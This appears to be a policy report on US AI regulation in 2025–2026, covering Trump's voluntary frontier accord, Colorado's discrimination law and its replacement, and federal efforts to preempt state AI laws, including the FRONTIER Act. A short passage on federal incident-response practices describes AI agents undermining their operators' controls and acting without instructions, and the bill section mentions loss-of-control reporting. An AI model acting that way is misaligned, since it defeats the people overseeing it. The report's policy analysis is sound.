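| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biology | Those that pass a classified threshold for cyber ability | The signatories' frontier models |
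| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Up to 30 days' early access | No reports or access among the four layers |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by models |
| Outside auditor | No | No | Yes |

As written, the accord's outside audits go further than SB 53. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the agreement in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord states that it may eventually "make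 sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump also ordered the executive branch that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The testing centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in sixteen months, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing.

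These practices returned to a danger that Lutnick's statement had not stressed, that of AI agents undermining their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices apply when an agent takes significant actions of this kind without instructions from anyone. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt, so the definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, which California's reporting law missed. The practices recommend, but do not require, reporting such events to the government. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, so the centre was still doing much the same job as the AI Safety Institute.

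### Did the equity sections doom the reporting rule?

The Republican platform's charge of "Radical Leftwing ideas" is one reason to blame the order's equity sections. Republicans would have struggled to make that charge against an order that only collected security information from a few companies and had no sections on equity or collective bargaining. Some Republicans might also have defended a separate order on national security, since the party's delegates were uneasy about AI.

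But a president can revoke one section of an order and leave the rest, whereas legislators must vote on a whole bill. The equity sections therefore could not defeat the reporting rule the way Powell's amendment may have defeated the school bill. Trump could have revoked section 7 and kept section 4.2. He revoked the whole order instead, and his administration's stated reasons were mostly about burdens on companies.

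The 2026 order is better evidence. It dealt with security and had no sections on equity or labour, yet it made testing voluntary and ruled out using it as a basis for licensing. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says Trump had been due to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Leaving out equity policy was therefore not enough to make Trump accept a compulsory rule. The comparison is imperfect, because early access to a model is more intrusive than a report about it, and Trump might have accepted a requirement only to report.

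The rival explanation is that Trump would have revoked any Biden order on AI, and that industry opposition was enough to ensure it. In support of this, Trump promised early on to revoke the order, and he did so as part of a general clear-out. However, he did not immediately discard all of Biden's AI policy. Biden's January 2025 order on building AI data centres stayed in force until July, and the testing institute outlasted both orders. Industry was also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing. Opposition from investors such as Andreessen helps explain why mandatory requirements ended while voluntary testing, which companies could shape and refuse, continued.

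Biden's use of an executive order also mattered. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for acting without Congress. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he says the order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing bipartisan support for legislation. It is hard to know whether Congress would have passed anything, but a statute would have been harder to undo because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

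On the survival scale, the federal reporting rule went from enacted to dead, while the testing work continued under another name. The 10^26 threshold survives in California and New York law. The evidence suggests that the rule died because it was compulsory and a single president could cancel it, and that the equity sections supplied part of the public justification for cancelling it.

Congress could still restore a compulsory rule, with or without the civil rights provisions. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act as an example of a bill that would require evaluation before deployment. It also cites the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft on transparency and security testing for frontier models.

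## Colorado's AI Act and the dispute over discrimination policy

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI and discrimination. The law would have required companies to take care that software did not discriminate when it helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Legislators replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The parties already disagreed about when an unequal result counts as discrimination, so the law's own subject was a partisan issue. Some opponents also tied the law to the newer dispute over "woke" chatbots.

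### What the 2024 act required

State senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 less than a month before the 2024 session ended. LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists nine sponsors, all Democrats. The version that the Colorado General Assembly first printed required developers to use "reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination", and the final text kept that duty in slightly different words.

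The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concerned whether, or on what terms, people got education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The definition did not depend on computing power, so it could cover a simple program that ranked tenants without covering a frontier model that wrote poems.

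The act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using AI "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Differential treatment means treating people differently because of the characteristic, while differential impact means applying the same standard to everyone when it disadvantages one group more than others. The definition excluded systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

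The act required both developers, who made the systems, and deployers, who used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. If a company followed the act's detailed requirements, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

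### A hiring tool under the act

Suppose an employer uses a tool to score job applicants and interviews those with high scores. The tool passes 80 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. That gap would not by itself have violated Colorado's AI Act, because the Act's definition of discrimination covered only unlawful results. American employment law has long allowed claims against tests that screen out one group more often, even if the employer meant no harm. But an employer can defend a test that measures something the job requires.

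The developer would have had to tell the employer what kinds of data it used to train the tool, how it tested the tool for discrimination, and what the tool's known limits were. The employer would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, repeated every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. In the assessment, the employer would have analysed the risk of discrimination and recorded the steps it took to address that risk. For example, it might have found that the tool marked people down for career breaks, which were more common among the women and irrelevant to the job. It could then have removed that factor or stopped using the tool.

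The employer had 90 days to notify the attorney general if it discovered that the tool had caused unlawful discrimination. A developer that received a credible report of discrimination also had 90 days to warn the attorney general and its other known customers.

The act would have required employers to tell applicants about the tool before making a decision. Rejected applicants could have obtained the main reasons, including how much the tool contributed. They could also have corrected wrong information and appealed, with a person reviewing the appeal if technically feasible. The act did not require employers to pass men and women at equal rates. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could have skipped the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the tool on their own data.

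### Two years of doubts and delays

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on 17 May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which collects criticisms that support the company's case, quotes more of his signing statement. Polis feared that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation. He also objected that the act regulated results "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct.

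Business groups had raised their own objections that spring. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the act could harm useful existing applications of AI, and the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association said it would hold back innovation. Employers also had reason to worry about the act's scope, because a "substantial factor" included any AI-generated content about a person that somebody used as a basis for a consequential decision. For example, a manager who asked a chatbot to summarise a CV might have been using a high-risk system under the act.

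Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser said they intended to revise the act, but they could not agree on how. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and other leading Colorado Democrats asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, and in August Weiser called it "really problematic". In a special session that month, legislators considered a bill that would have replaced most of the act with light transparency rules, but they only moved the act's starting date from February to 30 June 2026.

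### The federal charge and the lawsuits

In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump used Colorado's act as his example, claiming that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser over the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

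xAI argued that the act would make it alter its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's views on race, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of speech. The company also complained that the act reached conduct outside Colorado and left "historical discrimination" and other central terms too vague. Its last claim was that the exception for diversity broke the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the state was banning discrimination it disliked and permitting discrimination it favoured.

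The Justice Department focused on equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department argued that the act both compelled and authorised discrimination. In the department's view, the diversity exception authorised it, and the duty of care compelled it because a company worried about liability for unequal results would adjust its system by race or sex until the results looked equal. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said in a Justice Department statement (2026) that such laws required companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

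The charge about the diversity exception was partly right. An employer that used AI to find and invite more female applicants would not have breached the act. But the exception applied only to widening the applicant pool, not to choosing from it, and it did not override other laws. A man rejected because of his sex could still have sued under existing discrimination law.

Much of xAI's evidence had little to do with hiring or lending. The company cited rival chatbots' answers on gun control and Google's pictures of non-white popes and Vikings. It also cited a test in which a blogger asked whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Grok's answer was to drive, while its rivals' was to walk. xAI attributed the rivals' answer to "eco-bias", but they had more likely failed a trick question. The linkage to unrelated controversies is clearest here, because the act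 applied to a chatbot only when somebody used it in a consequential decision, and it stated that none of its duties could restrict constitutional rights to free speech. The act could still have affected xAI, which told the court that businesses in health care and legal services already used its products to help make decisions in vital areas. The company's terms for business customers also do not expressly forbid high-stakes automated decisions.

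### Would the act have made models less accurate?

Whether accuracy and fairness conflict depends on why a tool's results are unequal. Suppose a hiring tool predicts who will do the job well, and it underrates women because it penalises career breaks. Correcting that mistake makes the predictions more accurate and also narrows the gap between men and women.

Suppose the tool predicts equally well for men and women, but a larger share of the men who applied have the required experience. The employer could equalise the pass rates only by interviewing some women with lower scores than men it rejected. Federal lawyers thought the act would push companies to do this, and Fox News quotes their claim that the act put preferred outcomes above "accurate and merit-based outputs".

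The act did not require that adjustment, since a gap that reflected a genuine job requirement would usually be lawful. But a cautious employer might still have made it to avoid an investigation. Nobody knows how many would have, because the act never took effect. The phrase "false results" is also imprecise. A hiring score is a prediction, and an employer that lowers the pass mark for one group changes its own decision without making the prediction false.

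### The replacement

Weiser did not oppose the federal intervention and agreed to suspend enforcement. A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*. The arrangement also covered any replacement law the legislature passed that session, so the parties evidently expected one.

Rodriguez's new bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May, passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and was signed by Polis on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026) gives the House vote as 57 to 6. The sponsors this time included a Republican senator, Mark Baisley (BillTrack50, 2026). The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

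| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Technology that uses personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and tests and safeguards against discrimination | Uses, limits, categories of training data and instructions for use |
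| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | Not required, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| Public statement on managing discrimination risks | Required | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the tool's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a plain account of the decision and the tool's role, with more about the data on request |
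| Correcting wrong information | Required | Required, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | No general duty |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognised risk framework | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation |

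Under the new law, the employer in the example would no longer have to look for the gap between men and women. It would have to tell applicants that it used the tool, explain the tool's role to those it rejected, and offer them a review where commercially reasonable. The law does not define algorithmic discrimination and has no exception for diversity.

The new law is stricter in a few respects. A human reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn a decision and may not simply defer to the tool. When someone sues under existing discrimination law, a court must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. A bank under equivalent federal supervision no longer automatically counts as compliant, although lenders can rely on notices they already send under federal credit law.

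The replacement removed the most expensive duties for businesses and much of their uncertainty. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review and don't score or rank anyone, such as one a manager uses to summarise a CV.

From a civil rights perspective, the main loss is the ability to detect patterns of discrimination. A rejected woman sees only her own case, but the employer and the developer can compare the 40% and 20% rates. The 2024 act required them to make that comparison and keep a record that the attorney general could demand. Existing law still forbids the discrimination, but someone has to suspect it before they can challenge it. On privacy, deployers no longer have to publish a detailed account of the information they collect or remind people of any right to opt out of profiling under the state's privacy law.

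### Diversity policy or compliance cost?

The sequence of events suggests that concern about cost shaped the replacement law more than the dispute over diversity did. Businesses opposed the act before Polis signed it, and leading Democrats accepted much of their case. Legislators were already considering a transparency law in August 2025, four months before the federal order that named Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes the replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between supporters of consumer protection and people worried about costs and about companies avoiding the state. If legislators had only wanted to answer the charge of favouring diversity, they could have deleted the exception and kept the impact assessments.

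Federal pressure more plausibly explains the timing. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators had tried to amend the act for two years, across three sessions. They then passed a replacement within 15 days of the Justice Department's intervention. The suspension of enforcement may also have weakened the act's defenders. They could no longer refuse a compromise and wait for 30 June, because refusing would have left them with a law that nobody could enforce.

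Legislators would probably have acted in May anyway, because the session was about to end, the June deadline was close, and they had a plan ready. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says a bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes, though it lists federal efforts to override state laws among the concerns that led to the committee's creation.

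The two explanations also overlap. Polis's objection to regulating results "regardless of intent" was part of the old dispute over discrimination, and he raised it two years before the Justice Department did. A duty that covers unintended results also costs more, because companies have to measure outcomes to comply. Removing the duty satisfied both people who thought it too expensive and people who thought it wrong in principle, much as dropping the bias test had in Idaho. The broad vote in 2026 therefore cannot show which objection mattered more to legislators.

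The duty of reasonable care was enacted but dropped before it ever applied to a company. The rights to notice, correction and review survived in weaker form and are due to start on 1 January 2027. By mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on any of the constitutional claims. xAI can ask for an injunction up to 28 days after Weiser completes the rules for the new law. He cannot penalise violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the two weeks afterwards.

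## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

The Justice Department's case against Colorado concerned one law, but in 2025 and 2026 Republicans in Congress and the White House also tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws as a group. The Senate rejected their first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1 after a dispute over its effects on children and country musicians. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed combining preemption with mandatory audits of frontier developers, and opponents of preemption rejected the whole package.

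### Why the moratorium was in a budget bill

The moratorium began in the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. As first proposed, it would have stopped states from regulating AI for a decade. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local rules was making it harder for American companies to compete with China. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

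A budget bill was attractive to Republicans because it could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. It must also satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps out provisions mainly about something other than the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test.

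Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the first Senate version renamed it a "temporary pause" and required states to observe it to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this complied with them.

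Cruz's solution tied the moratorium to tax cuts and broadband funding. Republicans who wanted the tax cuts had a reason to accept it, but states that wanted to keep their AI laws risked losing broadband money. Putting the moratorium in the budget bill also gave individual Republicans unusual bargaining power because the votes were close. The bill eventually passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House 218 to 214. Had the moratorium survived the Senate, it would still have faced opposition in the House, where Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members who said they would not approve a final bill that included it.

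### Children, musicians and conservatives

The moratorium covered nearly every kind of state AI law, and its opponents focused on the ones that protected sympathetic people. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". She belonged to a group of parents whose children had died because of online harms.

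Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, also brought musicians into the debate over state AI laws. Nashville's country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice or likeness without consent. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025), she wrote that states were preventing "Big Tech from exploiting children, creators, and conservatives".

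That list included conservatives, but none of Blackburn's examples of useful state laws protected people from political discrimination. The laws dealt with singers' voices, copyright, sexual images, and stalking by robots and drones. Many Republicans already believed that technology companies treated conservatives unfairly, so the mention of conservatives gave them a reason to distrust a measure that those companies wanted, though it did little to describe what the moratorium would do.

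The other two arguments were about the moratorium's text. It would have affected state laws on chatbots for children and on imitations of singers, so the people who defended those laws were raising a relevant objection. Its breadth drew their opposition. Rules on frontier models played little part in the public argument, although the moratorium would also have threatened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law later that year.

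State officials had another reason to object, because the moratorium would have taken away some of their power. Legislators from all 50 states opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Inside Privacy reports that 40 state attorneys general opposed it, while Blackburn puts the number at 37. The defense of state authority might have been enough to divide Republicans even without the concerns about children and musicians. These issues are hard to separate, since Blackburn and Sanders defended state power by pointing to the people state laws protected.

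### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

On the weekend before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. Their compromise would have kept the link to broadband money, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

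Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On Monday night she joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted against it.

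Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" had Blackburn not backed out, but he blamed outsiders for its failure. Brown and O'Brien report that his list of people who "hated the moratorium" included China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that supposedly wanted states to mandate "woke AI". He presented a disagreement among Republicans as part of the dispute over diversity policy, and left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him.

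Blackburn said the compromise had problems in its wording and could lead to greater harm. In her floor speech she complained that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and on AI imitations of artists, while the states had acted. She did not object to every federal override, and described her own Kids Online Safety Act and NO FAKES Act, the latter of which would protect people's voices and likenesses, as preemptive legislation. She wanted Congress to pass such protections before it stopped the states from providing them.

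The text partly supports her complaint about wording. Critics said that, despite the exemptions, a state could not enforce an AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If a state required chatbot companies to check users' ages and block certain conversations with minors, a company could argue in court that the checks were too burdensome, even though the law concerned child safety. The state would not know whether the exemption protected its law until a judge decided.

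Andrews reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expected many such lawsuits and a new patchwork of rules as a result. Cantwell said the compromise gave AI and social media companies "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation". The exemptions also did not address concerns about civil rights or consumer protection, so most members of the coalition against the moratorium had no reason to drop their opposition.

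Cruz's account is still partly right, because Blackburn's decision may have determined the result even though the final margin was 98 votes. Andrews counts her among four Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium from the beginning. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if every Democrat and all four Republicans had voted for the amendment to remove the moratorium, it would have passed 51 to 49. Without Blackburn, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and the amendment would have failed.

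The moratorium seems to have failed because a few Republicans could block it and Cruz failed to satisfy the one who had been willing to bargain. The 99–1 vote does not mean that nearly every senator disliked the idea. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters would have gained little by defending it and holding up the tax cuts. Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media opposed the moratorium, said that only hours before the vote it had looked as though it might survive.

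### An order, a framework and a policy statement

After the moratorium failed in the budget bill, its supporters kept looking for another way to pass it. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on preemption. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November 2025 Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

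Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws were "onerous" would also lose BEAD money intended for purposes other than building networks. Cruz had tried to apply much the same financial pressure, but under the order officials would decide which laws were onerous. The order exempted child safety, the subject that had done so much damage to the moratorium.

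A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but he can tell government lawyers to sue and agencies to set conditions on grants, within the limits Congress has set. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that Trump had no authority to eliminate state laws or forbid states to regulate AI. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the withholding of broadband money.

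On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. A day before the framework appeared, PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026) reported that Blackburn had published a rival draft. Hers would also create national rules, but state attorneys general could still enforce child protection measures and hold developers liable for defective or unreasonably dangerous products, concerns that Cruz's exemptions had not settled.

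The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, took a different legal route. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that relied on implied preemption, the doctrine that a state law must give way where it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress has not expressly said so. The proposal used Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that federal rules could displace, though Colorado had already replaced the act by then.

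EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which a court can reject. The order, the framework and the proposal all pressured states, as the federal suit did in Colorado and the White House memo did in Utah. But only Congress could enact a general override, and the Senate's 60-vote rule meant it would need Democratic votes.

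### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write a bill that both parties could support. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed the draft. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

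Unlike the 2025 moratorium, their bargain included a federal safety rule to replace the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says they would also have to hire "independent verification organizations", private auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

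These auditors, unlike those in Illinois, would also judge whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. One might have expected ARI to welcome this, since it had criticised California's SB 53 as too weak.

In exchange, the draft would override, for three years, every state law "specifically targeting" the development of AI models. States could still apply general laws, hear ordinary lawsuits, and regulate how people used or deployed AI. For example, a state could ban chatbots that encouraged self-harm, but it could not require developers to train their models differently or test them before release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that critics considered development the more important stage for safety.

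The override also covered more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would affect a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. Her office also said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Responses to the draft focused mainly on preemption. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, said she would applaud serious regulation but that tying the states' hands was "not acceptable". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* also quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who called it "a generational mistake". The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticised the override. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix,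 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They included Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI safety bill the White House had opposed in Utah. In the letter, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, the lawmakers predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the provision in court to strike down state measures. This fear was reasonable because developers could dispute the boundary between development and use. A developer could argue that a law on what its chatbot may tell children was really a law on how to build it, because changing the model's behaviour might require retraining.

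Industry was more supportive, but divided. Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some groups representing industry, labour and civil society opposed it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, argued that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the United States fall behind China.

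In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But he thought the sweeping preemption tied to its safety rules made the draft worse than no law, and he wanted Congress to fix it.

The sponsors could not drop the provision overriding state laws, because it was also their main way of attracting Republicans. Members of Congress who supported audits but valued state laws more would oppose a bill that included it, while Republicans who accepted audits only to get a national standard would oppose a bill without it. If both groups were large enough, they could defeat either version, even if most members had no objection to the audits.

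The draft's length also caused difficulties. It covered layoffs, schools, fraud, cybersecurity, research grants and data centre cooling. One section would have required employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Such provisions might have attracted supporters who cared more about jobs than catastrophe, but they would also have sent the bill to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the bill. Eleven bills containing most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July, while the frontier safety rules went into a separate bill.

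### How the FRONTIER Act changed the bargain

Obernolte, Trahan and their four allies introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It has stricter safety rules and a narrower override of state laws than the June draft, but the override no longer has an expiry date. The table compares the official summary of the June draft with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

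| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those specifically about the development of AI models | Those placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
| Duration of the override | Three years | No limit |
| State powers kept | General laws, ordinary lawsuits, and rules on use and deployment | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and the state's own use of AI |
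| Check that a developer follows its plan | Licensed auditor, for revenue above $500 million | Every year, for revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Check that the plan is good enough | Same auditor and threshold | Continuing, for revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Federal power to stop a model | None listed | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |

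The FRONTIER Act would address several criticisms of the state laws. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans, so a company could no longer comply with a plan that promised almost nothing. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The test for the largest developers' safeguards would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An auditor who believed that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

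The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only if the Secretary again found a danger. Deliberate violations could lead to prison. The inclusion of this power in a bipartisan federal bill is striking because Newsom had vetoed a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and New York had dropped its own. Unlike with those bans, however, the government could use the federal power only against a specific danger and would have to justify its order.

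Section 9(b) of the bill would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. These are disclosure about catastrophic risks (including a company's plans and test results), outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reports to government of safety and security incidents.

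According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would probably not affect the California laws on training data and watermarks, since neither deals with catastrophic risk. Unions worried about software that monitors workers would also have less to fear than under the June draft.

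The savings clauses in Section 9(c) let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, and regulate businesses and people who use AI through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law. But such rules may not impose substantive duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. The exception for minors does not have that restriction, and it covers rules on sexual content, self-harm, exploitation, age checks and parental controls. States may also set rules for the AI their own governments buy and use.

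The child protection plans in Fiefia's Utah bill would have a good chance of surviving under the exception for minors, while its safety plans and general incident reports would fall within the prohibited areas. Child protection had been the most damaging issue for the 2025 moratorium, and the sponsors had written an exception for it before overnight negotiations were needed.

Some of the wording could still lead to lawsuits. Section 9(b) forbids "new" duties without defining "new", which could mean duties adopted after the federal act, or duties that go beyond existing law whenever the state adopted them. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, because it names laws that states had already passed. The incident-reporting clause is also broad, covering incidents "involving an AI model" without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophes. It might therefore prevent a state from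 requiring reports from smaller developers that the federal act does not cover.

### The argument over one national standard

The case for a national standard is strongest for the kind of danger the FRONTIER Act addresses. A cyberattack or a biological weapon would not stop at a state border, and a company normally trains one model for the whole country. The federal government can use classified information, license auditors nationally and act quickly against a dangerous model, none of which a state can easily do. If fifty states set different requirements, developers might spend effort on paperwork instead of safety.

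Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, says the aim is "a harmonized national approach" and that preemption is not an end in itself. At a December debate reported by Keith, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

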